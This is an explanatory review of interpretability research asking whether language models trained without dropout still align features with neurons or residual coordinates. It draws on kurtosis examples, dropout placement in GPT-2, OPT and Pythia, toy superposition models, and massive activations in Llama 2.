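# Evidence of neuron-basis alignment in language models trained without dropout

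## Neurons, coordinates and which language models were trained without dropout

A large language model turns text into long vectors of numbers and computes its predictions from them. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain how such models work inside, want to know whether a single number in such a vector means something by itself. If it does, they can study a model one number at a time. If only combinations of many numbers have meaning, the individual numbers are coordinates along arbitrary axes, and researchers first have to find the meaningful combinations.

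Dropout is a training method that sets randomly chosen entries of a vector to zero at each step. Some researchers have argued that this pushes a model to align its features (the properties of the text that it represents) with single entries. But developers have mostly stopped using dropout for large models, according to Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025) in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*.

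Language models trained without dropout still show structure tied to individual coordinates. A few of their coordinates have enormous values, and some single units in their feed-forward layers track recognisable properties of the text and affect the output. Dropout is therefore not necessary for this kind of structure, though this doesn't show how much dropout adds to it in models that are trained with it.

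### Two sets of axes in a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. Each layer takes these vectors as input and adds its output back to them. Attention layers move information between tokens, while MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers, also called feed-forward layers, process each token separately. Each entry in a token's running vector is called a residual coordinate. The smallest version of GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019, has 768 residual coordinates.

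The MLP layer has its own, larger internal vector. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, write the layer as

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}x + b_{\text{in}}) + b_{\text{out}}$$

Here $x$ is the residual stream after a rescaling step. The matrix $W_{\text{in}}$ expands it from 768 entries to 3,072 in GPT-2 small. The elementwise nonlinearity $\sigma$ then changes each of the 3,072 entries separately. ReLU, a common choice, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged; GPT-2 uses GELU, a smoother variant. The down-projection $W_{\text{out}}$ shrinks the vector back to 768 entries, which the layer adds to the residual stream.

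An MLP neuron is one entry of the MLP's internal vector after $\sigma$ and before $W_{\text{out}}$. Its row of $W_{\text{in}}$ determines which inputs activate it, and its column of $W_{\text{out}}$ determines what it adds to the residual stream. GPT-2 medium has 24 layers with 4,096 neurons each, or 98,304 in all. Some papers also call residual coordinates "neurons", which is unfortunate because the two kinds of axis have a very different mathematical status.

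The axes of the residual stream are interchangeable with any others. Take a rotation matrix $R$, so that $R^\top R = I$, and rotate the whole stream from $x$ to $Rx$. Then replace every matrix that reads from the stream, such as $W_{\text{in}}$, with $W_{\text{in}}R^\top$, and every matrix that writes to it, such as $W_{\text{out}}$, with $RW_{\text{out}}$. A reading layer now computes

$$(W_{\text{in}}R^\top)(Rx) = W_{\text{in}}x$$

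which is exactly what it computed before. The writing layers put their results into the rotated stream, so everything stays consistent from the first layer to the last. The model makes the same predictions, but each of its residual coordinates is now a mixture of all the old ones.

The rescaling step before each layer complicates this only slightly. A simple version, RMSNorm with one learned scale, divides the vector by a quantity that depends on its length, which rotation does not change. The older LayerNorm depends slightly on the axes because it also subtracts the mean of the coordinates and multiplies each coordinate by its own learned scale. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, removed that dependence from a 200-million-parameter model and found that it trained just as well. They then checked the symmetry by rotating the trained model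 at random. Its loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, was about 3.02 before rotation. The rotations raised the loss on average, but by much less than the difference between two training runs with different random seeds. The trained model therefore worked about as well without its original axes, even with the rounding errors of real hardware.

The same trick fails inside the MLP layer, because of $\sigma$. Two neurons are enough to see it. Let their values before a ReLU be $(1, -1)$. Applying the ReLU gives $(1, 0)$, and rotating that by 45 degrees gives about $(0.71, 0.71)$. Rotating first gives $(1.41, 0)$, which the ReLU leaves unchanged. The results differ, so no adjustment of the rotation's place in the calculation will hide it:

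$$\sigma(Rz) \neq R\,\sigma(z)$$

Reordering the neurons preserves the function, but mixing them changes it. The same argument applies to Llama's gated MLP layers because they multiply two internal vectors entry by entry.

A privileged basis is a set of axes that the architecture or the training process treats differently from other directions. The architecture makes MLP neurons a privileged basis, with or without dropout, but features need not lie along individual neurons. A layer can store more features than it has neurons, which is called superposition. A single neuron may then respond to several unrelated things, in which case it is called polysemantic. Basis alignment means that features or large values lie along single axes more often than they would by chance, and whether it occurs has to be measured.

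Some alignment with neurons is expected, so the question is how much there is. The architecture gives almost no reason to expect alignment with residual coordinates, so any that appears there must come from training. Possible causes include dropout and the optimiser, the rule that turns errors into weight updates.

### What it means for an axis to be special

Papers in this area use similar words for claims of quite different strength. The weakest claim is that an axis has unusual statistics. For example, its values may be far larger than those of other axes, or it may be almost always inactive and occasionally very active. The usual test is kurtosis, which measures how heavy a distribution's tails are.

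Claiming that an axis carries an interpretable feature goes further and requires evidence involving the text. A researcher can label tokens by some property and measure how well the axis tracks the labels, or train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the property from the axis. Gurnee and colleagues ran several hundred automatic tests using labels. For each neuron and each yes-or-no label, they calculated how much splitting the tokens by the label reduces the variance in the neuron's activity. One neuron in GPT-2 medium is active almost exactly when the previous token contains a comma.

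Neither result shows that the model uses the axis. To test that, researchers set the axis to zero or some other fixed value, a procedure called ablation, and see what changes downstream. Gurnee and colleagues ablated a neuron in layer 4 of GPT-2 medium by deleting its contribution to the input of one attention head, a subunit of an attention layer, in the layer above. When they removed positive activity, the head attended less to the first token of the text and produced a larger output, which means the neuron had been helping to switch the head off.

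A neuron or coordinate can have one of these properties without another. A residual coordinate that has the value 60 on every token has extreme statistics but carries no information about the text. A neuron may track French text closely while later layers make no use of it. A polysemantic neuron may matter a good deal to the output although no single label fits it. Evidence for one claim should therefore not count as evidence for another without further argument.

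All of the tests also need a random-rotation control, because a search through thousands of neurons can find a good match for a label even if thousands of random directions would do just as well. The researcher rotates the activations at random, repeats the whole measurement, including the search for the best axis, and compares the results. If the rotated axes do as well as the originals, the information is present in the layer but has no particular tie to its neurons or coordinates.

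Gurnee and colleagues used a version of the control when they searched for neurons that behave alike in separately trained models. They looked for each neuron's best match in another model, then looked again after multiplying that model's activations by a random matrix, which acts approximately as a rotation. They counted only the amount by which the first match was stronger than the second. When they altered a neuron that affects the model's confidence, however, they compared it with 20 random neurons. This is a sensible way to show that the neuron is unusual among neurons, but it can't show that neurons are better units than random directions.

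### A worked example of kurtosis

Kurtosis appears so often in the evidence on residual coordinates that it deserves a closer look. For a vector with $d$ entries and mean $\bar{x}$ it is

$$\text{kurtosis} = \frac{\frac{1}{d}\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^4}{\left(\frac{1}{d}\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2\right)^2}$$

Elhage and colleagues treat the coordinates of the residual stream at one token as samples from a distribution, calculate their kurtosis, and average the result over many tokens. A Gaussian has a kurtosis of 3.

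They expect a kurtosis of 3 without a privileged basis because each feature would then point in a random direction. In a space with many dimensions, the entries of a random direction look like independent draws from a Gaussian, up to a common scale. The residual stream is a sum of such directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature, and a sum of independent Gaussians is also Gaussian, with a kurtosis of 3. Even a strong feature contributes only about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of its size to each coordinate. In their own model, the kurtosis was far above 3, but it was almost exactly 3 after a random rotation of the same activations.

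In a made-up residual stream with 4,096 coordinates, 4,095 are drawn from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and the last has the value 60. The mean of the whole vector is close enough to zero to ignore. The ordinary coordinates contribute about 4,095 to the sum of squares and the outlier contributes 3,600, so the average square is about 1.88. But the ordinary coordinates contribute only about 12,285 to the sum of fourth powers, while the outlier contributes 12,960,000, so the average fourth power is about 3,167. Dividing by $1.88^2$ gives a kurtosis of about 900.

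A random rotation spreads the 60 over all 4,096 coordinates, at a typical size of $60/\sqrt{4096}$, or about 0.94. Each coordinate then looks like a Gaussian with a variance of 1.88 instead of 1, and the kurtosis falls back to about 3. The control correctly detects that the original basis was special, but only one of its axes was. Deleting the outlier from the unrotated vector also lowers the kurtosis to about 3, because the other 4,095 coordinates had no structure.

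A vector can also have moderately heavy tails in every coordinate. If each coordinate follows a Laplace distribution, for example, which has a sharper peak and fatter tails than a Gaussian, the kurtosis is 6. Basis alignment then extends to every axis, but the score is 150 times smaller than in the example with a single outlier. The size of a kurtosis score is therefore a poor guide to how many axes are special. Recalculating it without the few largest coordinates takes little compute and gives more information.

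Elhage and colleagues point out that even a kurtosis of 3 does not prove that the basis is unprivileged, since features whose own values follow a Gaussian could also produce it. Gurnee and colleagues also calculate kurtosis for a single neuron over 100 million tokens. In that case, a high value means that the neuron is occasionally far more active than usual. This measurement describes one axis across tokens and does not compare different axes.

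### Where dropout acts

During training, dropout with rate $p$ sets each entry of a vector to zero with probability $p$, independently of the others. Standard implementations multiply the surviving entries by $1/(1-p)$ to keep the average the same, and switch dropout off after training. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues introduced the method in 2012 with a rate of 0.5, to stop networks from memorising their training data and to keep units from relying too heavily on one another. Liu and colleagues report that the usual rate in language models was 0.1 by the time of GPT-2, BERT and T5. Large models now typically see most of their training text only once, so they are less likely to memorise it, and Liu and colleagues got better models without dropout.

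Dropout depends on the choice of coordinates. If $R$ is a rotation, setting one entry of $Rx$ to zero removes a mixture of all the entries of $x$ rather than a single entry. The location of dropout matters as much as its rate. Applying it to vectors in the residual stream gives residual coordinates a special role during training that the architecture does not give them, whereas applying it inside the MLP layer adds to a special role that neurons already have.

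Hugging Face's *Source code for transformers.modeling_gpt2* shows where GPT-2 applies dropout. The MLP code applies the expanding matrix, the nonlinearity, the down-projection and then dropout, so there is no dropout on the MLP neurons themselves. Attention layers likewise apply dropout after their final projection, before the result joins the residual stream. The code also applies dropout to the token embeddings, the vectors with which the residual stream begins, and to attention weights, the numbers that determine how much each token draws on the others. Gurnee and colleagues also note that their retrained copies of GPT-2 have no dropout on MLP neurons, when they consider, and largely discount, dropout as a reason for the near-duplicate neurons they found.

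The code for OPT, a family of models that Meta released in 2022, has the same order of steps. In Hugging Face's *modeling opt*, dropout comes after the down-projection and immediately before the addition to the residual stream, with nothing between the nonlinearity and the down-projection. This evidence is somewhat indirect, because Meta trained OPT with its own code, metaseq, and the Hugging Face file is a separate implementation. Dropout on neurons is possible, since fairseq, an older Meta library, has an optional step for it right after the nonlinearity. The configuration file that Hugging Face hosts for the smallest OPT model lists an "activation dropout" of zero. However, Wu, in *Remove unused `activation_dropout`*, proposed deleting the field because the code didn't use it, so the zero doesn't settle whether OPT was trained with dropout on neurons.

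With the usual placement of dropout, GPT-2's training dropped coordinates of the MLP layer's output rather than individual neurons. Each coordinate is a weighted sum over all the neurons in the layer, so any influence on single neurons had to be indirect. If GPT-2's neurons turned out to be about as interpretable as those in a model trained without dropout, that would not show that dropping neurons has no effect.

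### Which models count as dropout-free

In this report, a model is dropout-free if its developers set the dropout rate to zero everywhere in pretraining, the first phase of training, in which the model learns to predict text. A model still counts as dropout-free if it was later fine-tuned with dropout.

OPT was trained with dropout. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022), in *OPT*, report a rate of 0.1 everywhere except the embeddings, which had none. This is easy to miss because researchers often study OPT alongside models trained without dropout. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, list several OPT models as equivalents of their own, meaning that they have the same architecture and the same number of non-embedding parameters. The two families also differ in activation function (ReLU in OPT, GELU in Pythia) and training data, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect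 of dropout.

Pythia itself is the clearest dropout-free case. EleutherAI, a research group, built this suite of models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters for scientific study, and the published training settings set both attention dropout and hidden dropout to zero. Gurnee and colleagues also give zero for the 160-million-parameter version, and the same value appears in a converted copy of that model's configuration, Hugging Face's *pythia-160m / config.json*. The file also lists a "classifier dropout" of 0.1, but this applies only to an extra component for classification tasks, not to pretraining. The model is easy to confuse when downloading with EleutherAI's *pythia-160m-alldropout*, which is apparently a variant with dropout.

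Configuration files are useful evidence but not proof. Software uses them to run or fine-tune a model, and somebody may have filled them in after training. The file for GPT-NeoX-20B, an earlier EleutherAI model, listed dropout on attention and hidden layers until a user, hails, pointed out in *Set dropout in config.json to be 0* that this conflicted with the model's paper. The user understood the paper to mean that the model was trained without dropout, and the maintainers accepted the correction. Hugging Face's *GPT-2* page lists default rates of 0.1 for residual, embedding and attention dropout, which match what Liu and colleagues report for the original GPT-2.

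| Model | Dropout rate in pretraining | Where it acts | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (OpenAI) | 0.1 | Embeddings, attention weights, outputs of attention and MLP layers | Stated by Liu and colleagues; placement from the code at Hugging Face |
| GPT-2 small and medium (retrained at Stanford) | 0.1 | MLP output, not MLP neurons | Stated by Gurnee and colleagues |
| OPT | 0.1 | Outputs of attention and MLP layers; not embeddings | Stated by Zhang and colleagues; placement from the code at Hugging Face |
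| Pythia | 0 | Nowhere | Stated by Biderman and colleagues |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 0 | Nowhere | Model's paper, according to hails; configuration file corrected later |
| LLaMA (first generation) | None reported | None reported | Silence, noted by Liu and colleagues |

The evidence that Llama, Meta's later family of open models, was trained without dropout is weaker than the evidence for Pythia. Liu and colleagues note only that the paper on the first generation does not report any use of dropout, and a paper can omit a training setting. Still, dropout would have been an odd choice for a model of that size and date, and an odd one to leave unmentioned, so it is reasonable to infer that the Llama models were trained without it. Common practice makes dropout unlikely in newer open models too, but confirming that a particular model used none requires a stated training setting.

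## Why dropout might align features with neurons, and what toy models show

Dropout randomly disables units during training, so each unit has to be useful by itself, which may also make it interpretable. *Analytic theory of dropout regularization* (2025), a mathematical analysis of training in small networks, gives some support to the first part of this argument. It finds that dropout reduces the correlations between hidden units. But uncorrelated units can each respond to a mixture of features, so this finding doesn't establish that features align with neurons.

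A more careful version of the argument starts from symmetry:

1. Dropout sets single coordinates to zero, so the noise it adds to a vector depends on the choice of axes.
2. Rotating the features therefore changes the training loss, even where the network would compute the same function without dropout.
3. Training searches for a low loss, so it should prefer some orientations of the features to others.

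Features in a network trained with dropout should therefore settle in a particular relation to the axes. This doesn't imply, as people often conclude, that each feature will lie along its own axis, because a feature that points exactly halfway between two axes also has a particular relation to them. In *200 COP in MI: Exploring Polysemanticity and Superposition*, a list of open problems, interpretability researcher Neel Nanda asks whether dropout makes features "more (or less!) aligned" with the hidden coordinates.

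### What dropout costs a single feature

Suppose that a later layer reads a feature from a vector $h$ with weights $w$, so that $y = \sum_i w_i h_i$. Dropout with the usual rescaling multiplies each $h_i$ by $m_i/(1-p)$, where $m_i$ is 0 with probability $p$ and 1 otherwise. This factor is 1 on average, so $y$ is still correct on average. The factor's variance is $p(1-p)/(1-p)^2$, or $p/(1-p)$. Because dropout treats the coordinates independently, their variances add up:

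$$\mathrm{Var}(y) = \frac{p}{1-p}\sum_i w_i^2 h_i^2$$

For a squared-error loss, the expected loss under dropout is the loss without dropout plus this variance. Rotating $h$ and $w$ together leaves $\sum_i w_i h_i$ unchanged but generally changes $\sum_i w_i^2 h_i^2$, as the second premise requires. *ASNI* (2019), a paper on a variant of dropout, likewise notes that the penalty from standard dropout in a linear model is not invariant under rotation.

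Suppose $p = 0.1$ and a feature of length 1 has a matching readout ($w = h$). If the feature lies on one axis, the sum is 1 and the added variance is 0.111. If it lies halfway between two axes, each entry is about 0.707, each term of the sum is 0.25, and the added variance is 0.056. Spreading the feature evenly over $n$ coordinates divides the variance by $n$, so this term favours spreading features over aligning them with neurons.

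When $w = h$, the sum in the dropout penalty is $\sum_i h_i^4$. For a vector of length 1 with $d$ entries that average zero, the kurtosis is exactly $d$ times this sum, so the penalty is proportional to the feature's kurtosis. The penalty is lowest when all entries have the same size and half of them are negative, which gives a kurtosis of 1. A random direction has a kurtosis of about 3. A network that minimised only this term would have a privileged basis, but its features would be as far from the axes as possible. The usual kurtosis test could easily miss this, because the sum of many such features looks Gaussian if their sign patterns are unrelated.

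Dropout also gives a reason to concentrate a feature in few coordinates, because a feature spread over $n$ coordinates is left untouched with probability $(1-p)^n$. At a dropout rate of $p = 0.1$, this probability is 90% for one coordinate and 35% for ten. However, spreading a feature makes it much less likely that dropout removes all of it.

| Outcome at $p = 0.1$ | Feature on one coordinate | Feature spread over two |
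|---|---|---|
| Untouched (reads as 1.11) | 90% | 81% |
| Half lost (reads as 0.56) | Impossible | 18% |
| Entirely lost (reads as 0) | 10% | 1% |
| Added variance | 0.111 | 0.056 |

The better arrangement depends on how large a reading the later layers need. If a later step needs a reading above 0.5, it succeeds 90% of the time with one coordinate and 99% with two. If it needs a reading above 0.6, using two coordinates reduces its success rate from 90% to 81%.

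Spreading also creates noise in the readouts of other features. Suppose a two-coordinate vector holds two perpendicular features, and only feature A is active. If both features lie on the axes, dropping A's coordinate has no effect on the readout of B. If both lie on the diagonals, B's readout is zero only because two contributions cancel, so dropping just one coordinate makes it nonzero. The variance in B's readout is then 0.056, which offsets the reduction in A's variance from spreading, and the total is 0.111 in both arrangements. Adding a ReLU after the readout favors spreading again, because it removes the negative half of the noise in B and lowers the total to 0.083.

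Even with two features and two coordinates, then, the preferred orientation depends on the rest of the network.

### A proof for linear networks

For linear networks with one hidden layer, the answer is known exactly. Mianjy, Arora and Vidal (2018), in *On the Implicit Bias of Dropout*, study a network that learns a linear map from uncorrelated inputs, with dropout on the hidden units. Averaged over the noise, its training objective is the ordinary squared loss plus

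$$\frac{p}{1-p}\sum_i \lVert u_i\rVert^2\,\lVert v_i\rVert^2$$

where $v_i$ holds the weights into hidden unit $i$ and $u_i$ holds the weights out of it. This is the same penalty as before, now summed over all inputs and outputs.

Mianjy and colleagues prove that dropout equalises the hidden units, in the sense that $\lVert u_i\rVert\,\lVert v_i\rVert$ is the same for every $i$ at any global optimum. The reasoning is easiest to follow in an autoencoder, a network that reproduces its input, when the encoder and decoder share the same weights. Rotating the hidden layer leaves the ordinary loss unchanged, so an optimal network must already have the rotation with the smallest dropout penalty. Rotation also preserves the total squared weight. The penalty is smallest when this total is split equally among the units, because a sum of squares whose terms have a fixed total is smallest when the terms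 are equal. They show that some rotation always achieves this equal split. In this autoencoder, every local minimum also has equalised units, however small the dropout rate.

Their simplest experiment has one input, one output and two hidden units. One unit could represent the only feature alone, but training with dropout gives both units weights of equal size, so the weight vector points 45 degrees from each axis. This happened at all three penalty strengths they tried, the weakest of which corresponds to a dropout rate of about 0.09. They also trained networks with 80 inputs, 120 outputs and either 20 or 80 hidden units. The units became equal there too, and did so faster when the penalty was stronger.

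The theorem concerns the load on each unit, which isn't quite the same as the direction of each feature. If two features are equally strong, giving each its own unit already equalises the units, so the penalty neither favours nor discourages that arrangement. But suppose an autoencoder with two hidden units holds two perpendicular features with squared weights of 3 and 1. With one feature per unit, the penalty is proportional to $3^2 + 1^2 = 10$. Rotating the hidden layer by 45 degrees gives each unit a squared weight of 2 and reduces the penalty to $2^2 + 2^2 = 8$. Dropout has broken the symmetry in this network, but it has also made the units polysemantic, since each now responds to both features.

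Dropout's effects are harder to predict in nonlinear networks. *Surprising properties of dropout in deep networks* (2016) shows that the dropout penalty in a deep network can be negative, so dropout can favour some sets of weights. The penalty also depends on the labels and often does not rise steadily with the dropout rate. A low rate and a high rate could therefore have opposite effects, as one of the toy experiments found.

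### Dropout in a small model of superposition

Nanda's suggestion was to add dropout to a small network that researchers at Anthropic had used to study superposition, known as the ReLU output model. Its input $x$ is a list of made-up features, most of them zero at any given time. It compresses the list into a shorter hidden vector $h$ and tries to recover it:

$$h = \mathrm{dropout}(Wx), \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

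The ReLU acts on the output, not on $h$. Without dropout, replacing $W$ with a rotated matrix $RW$ doesn't change the output, because $W^\top R^\top R W = W^\top W$. The hidden coordinates are therefore more like residual stream coordinates than MLP neurons, and any consistent relation between features and axes must come from training.

One LessWrong post on this question describes training many of these networks at different dropout rates. All features were equally important, and each was active 20% of the time. The post reports the direction of the largest feature weight vector in each trained network. With two hidden coordinates and no dropout, these directions were spread evenly around the circle. Low dropout rates pushed them away from the axes. Above about 50%, they gathered on the axes, and networks with more hidden coordinates also showed alignment at high rates. The effect disappeared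 or became much weaker when the features were dense, with many active at once. A commenter added that the kurtosis of the hidden vector also rises with the dropout rate.

At low dropout rates, features tend to point away from the axes. This agrees with the two-feature calculation, in which spreading gives a lower error once a ReLU has removed the negative noise. Neither the calculation nor the post explains why the effect reverses at high rates. The post's author had expected dropout to have little effect or to push features away from the axes.

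Edoardo Pona ran a similar experiment for a research hackathon and described it in *Superposition and Dropout*. The smaller networks compressed five features into two coordinates, and the larger ones compressed 20 into five. The features differed in importance, and the main dropout rate was 0.4. Without dropout, the smaller networks stored very sparse features as the five points of a regular pentagon. With dropout, they stored features in opposite pairs, one at each end of an axis, so two coordinates held at most four of the five features.

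The pentagon's geometry suggests why dropout discourages it. One feature lies at 0 degrees, with coordinates (1, 0), and its neighbour lies at 72 degrees, with coordinates (0.31, 0.95). If dropout at a rate of 0.4 removes the neighbour's second coordinate, rescaling turns the rest into (0.52, 0), which is the first feature at about half strength. Losing a coordinate does less damage when the features lie on the axes, because the affected feature disappears without turning into another one. Pona gives a related explanation based on $(1-p)^n$, but calls it mostly speculative.

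Dropout also made the networks worse at recovering their inputs, which could have changed how much superposition they used. Pona checked this by training a network without dropout only until it performed as badly as the one with dropout. The network without dropout still had much more superposition. At a dropout rate of 0.15, both performance and superposition were between those at rates of 0 and 0.4. One exception to the trend was dense features of unequal importance, where dropout encouraged weak representations of the less important features, which allowed more superposition.

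Pona saw alignment at a dropout rate of 0.4, but in the other post it appeared only above about 0.5. The difference in feature importance may explain this, or Pona's less formal way of judging alignment by looking at plots of the trained weights. Both are small, informal experiments with synthetic data and a single hidden layer. They are good evidence that dropout can create a privileged basis, because one clear example is enough to show that, but poor evidence of the dropout rate at which features in a transformer would start to align with neurons.

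### Redundant copies in networks with hidden nonlinearities

Networks that apply a nonlinearity to their hidden units are closer to a transformer's MLP layers. Researchers studying dropout in these networks have mostly looked at whether it makes them store information redundantly.

Marshall and Kirchner (2024), in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, treat dropout as a noisy channel that erases a fraction $D$ of the units at each layer. Without redundancy, the information that survives $N$ layers shrinks in proportion to $(1-D)^N$, so about 8% would remain after 24 layers at a dropout rate of 0.1. A redundant code can correct the errors at each layer and keep about 90% of the capacity throughout. They conclude that dropout encourages networks to spread information over many units and discourages codes with one feature per unit.

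The calculation overstates the pressure on a transformer like GPT-2, where dropout acts on what each layer adds to the residual stream but leaves what earlier layers added intact. The experiments are also less informative about axes than the theory. Marshall and Kirchner trained image networks with dropout rates from 0 to 80% and measured the eigenvalues of the activations' covariance matrix, which show how much the activations vary along their main directions. The eigenvalues fell off faster with more dropout, as the authors expect of a redundant code. But rotating the activations does not change these eigenvalues, so they cannot show whether features lie along units or between them.

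Redundancy can also reduce superposition. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) tested dropout in small MLPs with 16 to 128 hidden units, trained to decide whether the number of ones among certain input bits was odd or even. Bereska and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a few active features from a large learned set, to estimate how many units a layer would need to store its features without interference. As the dropout rate rose from 0 to 0.9, this number fell by up to 50%, most sharply in the narrowest networks, and accuracy fell too. They suggest that each feature takes up several units as a safeguard against dropout, which leaves room for fewer features. If so, a network can have less superposition while its features are spread over more units, and Pona's finding of less superposition would not by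 itself be a reason to expect alignment in larger networks.

Reing, Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2025) report a result that seems to point the other way in *Making Sense Of Distributed Representations With Activation Spectroscopy*. They searched a classifier of handwritten digits for groups of units whose joint on-off pattern affects the output, and found a much less distributed representation in a network trained with dropout. The disagreement is probably smaller than it looks, because their method filters out groups that repeat information available from a simpler group. If dropout makes a network keep three copies of a feature in three units, the feature is spread out in Marshall and Kirchner's sense, but a researcher can read it from any one of them.

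A feature copied equally onto two MLP neurons points halfway between their axes, so it is unaligned if alignment means lying along a single axis. Yet both neurons may be active only when the feature is present, and each could pass a test of whether a single neuron tracks a label. Dropout could therefore make individual neurons easier to interpret while moving features away from the axes. It won't necessarily do so, because noise in the units can also produce polysemantic neurons. Lecomte and colleagues show this in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, even for a network with enough neurons to give every feature its own. Two features land on the same neuron by chance at the start, and training strengthens the overlap.

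### What the argument predicts for language models

The symmetry argument and the toy models support the claim that dropout can privilege a basis, but not the claim that a basis needs dropout to be privileged. Other parts of a network can also single out axes. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) finds that activations tend to line up with whichever basis the activation function treats differently, and that applying a function such as tanh to each unit separately is enough to produce the effect. A follow-up, *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions* (2025), attributes alignment with individual units to this design choice. These results are relevant to MLP neurons, which have an elementwise nonlinearity. Residual coordinates have none, and Elhage and colleagues considered layer normalisation, numerical precision and the optimiser as possible causes of their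 alignment, but did not list dropout.

The claim that alignment requires dropout is the easiest to test. If it were true, Pythia and other models trained without dropout would have a residual stream with a kurtosis close to 3 and no consistent outliers in particular coordinates. Their MLP neurons would track properties of text no better than random directions in the same layer. A single well-controlled counterexample in the residual stream or the MLP neurons would refute the claim for that set of axes only.

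Predictions about how much dropout adds to alignment are less firm. GPT-2 and OPT used a rate of 0.1, far below the range in which the toy models aligned their features. In the experiment that varied the rate most widely, low dropout reduced alignment, and in the linear theory, low rates also favour spreading features across axes. Raising the rate from 0 to 0.1 should therefore do little to align features with axes, and might slightly reduce alignment. If alignment rose sharply at 0.1, the toy models would be a poor guide to transformers.

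The variance formula leads to a more specific prediction about outlier dimensions, the residual coordinates with unusually large values. If one layer writes 60 to a single coordinate and a later layer multiplies it by a weight of 0.1, the coordinate contributes 6 to the later layer's input, ignoring the rescaling step between them. Dropout at a rate of 0.1 removes this whole contribution one time in ten and gives it a variance of 4, or a standard deviation of 2. Spreading the same signal over 100 coordinates would reduce the standard deviation to 0.2. On this reasoning, dropout should discourage outlier dimensions, and they should develop more easily in models trained without it.

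These predictions apply most directly to residual coordinates, because GPT-2 and OPT apply dropout to the outputs of their layers, so it can affect single MLP neurons only indirectly. The argument would apply directly to MLP neurons only if a model applied dropout between the nonlinearity and the down-projection.

Comparing models with and without dropout also does not show whether a difference comes from the axes that dropout uses or from the added noise. *Data Dropout in Arbitrary Basis for Deep Network Regularization* (2017) describes a method that could separate the two. It drops components along the axes of a randomly chosen basis and picks a new basis after each pass through the training data. The paper aims to improve regularisation, but the same method would add the noise of dropout to a language model without favouring any fixed set of coordinates. If ordinary dropout changed how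 features align with neurons and this version did not, the choice of axes would be responsible.

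## Outlier dimensions and massive activations in Llama and other open models

Pythia was trained without dropout but has consistent outliers in particular residual coordinates, which suggests that alignment there doesn't require dropout. The Llama models, which were probably also trained without dropout, have them too. Some outliers are enormous but appear at only a few tokens in each text, while others are smaller and appear at most tokens. In Llama 2, these two kinds occupy different coordinates and seem to have different functions.

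### Massive activations in Llama 2

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, recorded the residual stream of Llama 2 and other open models after each layer. In one example from Llama 2 7B, the median magnitude was 0.2, the hundredth-largest was 10.6 and the largest was 2,622. They call a value a massive activation if its magnitude is larger than 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median. Llama 2 7B has at most four massive activations in a text, always in the same two coordinates.

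| Model | Residual coordinates | Tokens | Largest value | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 1415 and 2533 | First token; first full stop or newline | 2,622 | 0.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 2100 and 4743 | First token | 1,264 | 0.4 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 2070 and 3398 | First token; delimiters; some words, such as "and" and "of" | 7,100 | 0.3 |

Llama 2 70B has activation values above 15,000, and Llama 3 has massive activations at both tested sizes. GPT-2 was trained with a dropout rate of 0.1 and also has them, so dropout at that rate doesn't prevent them. Fine-tuning Llama 2 for chat left its massive activations almost unchanged.

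These values are much too concentrated to be a coincidence. If a vector with 4,096 entries points in a random direction, its largest entry is about six times its median entry in magnitude. At the affected tokens in Llama 2 7B, two entries are so large that the next layer's rescaling shrinks all the others to nearly zero.

To find out whether the model uses its massive activations, Sun, Chen and colleagues changed them in the layer where they first appear. Setting them to zero raised the 7B model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 5.47 to infinity and lowered its average accuracy on five benchmarks from 69% to 37%. Setting the same number of median-sized values to zero did no harm. Replacing the massive activations with their averages over 100 texts also did almost no harm, and perplexity stayed at 5.47. The 13B model behaved the same way.

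The model depends on massive activations but gets almost no information from how they vary between texts. They work like a bias, a constant that a layer adds regardless of its input. A massive activation marks a token as the first in the text or as a delimiter, but it reveals very little about the text's content.

### How a massive activation forms

Later work explains where the values come from. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced them through Llama 2, Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, and found the same sequence in all of them:

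1. Early attention layers push the first token's vector towards a particular direction, $s$. The first token can attend only to itself, so each attention layer applies the same linear map to it in every text.
2. One or two early layers, usually MLP layers, respond to this direction by writing extreme values to a few residual coordinates.
3. The residual stream carries these values forward. The layers in between typically add amounts that are 100 to 1,000 times smaller, so the values barely change.
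4. One or a few late layers write values of about the same size and opposite sign, which cancels them.

In Llama 2 7B, the MLP in layer 2 writes the massive activations and the MLP in layer 31, the second-to-last layer, cancels them. In Qwen3 8B, which has 36 layers, the MLP in layer 7 writes them and the MLPs in the last two layers cancel them.

The second step works because of Llama's gated MLP. Each MLP neuron computes two weighted sums of the layer's input $h$, passes one through a nonlinearity called SiLU, and multiplies the results. At the tokens that develop massive activations, SiLU leaves its input almost unchanged, so the neuron simply multiplies the two sums. In the neurons responsible, both sets of weights point in nearly the same direction, and the product becomes a square. The layer's output in residual coordinate $k$ is then approximately

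$$\lambda_k\,(s\cdot h)^2$$

Doubling the input's component along $s$ quadruples the output. Only a few coordinates have a very large $\lambda_k$, so most never spike. Those few spike together, in almost fixed proportions, because they share nearly the same $s$. Their factors are large because the down-projection has unusually large entries in the columns for particular MLP neurons. A few neurons therefore write to a few residual coordinates, and the structure is tied to individual axes in both the MLP's hidden layer and the residual stream.

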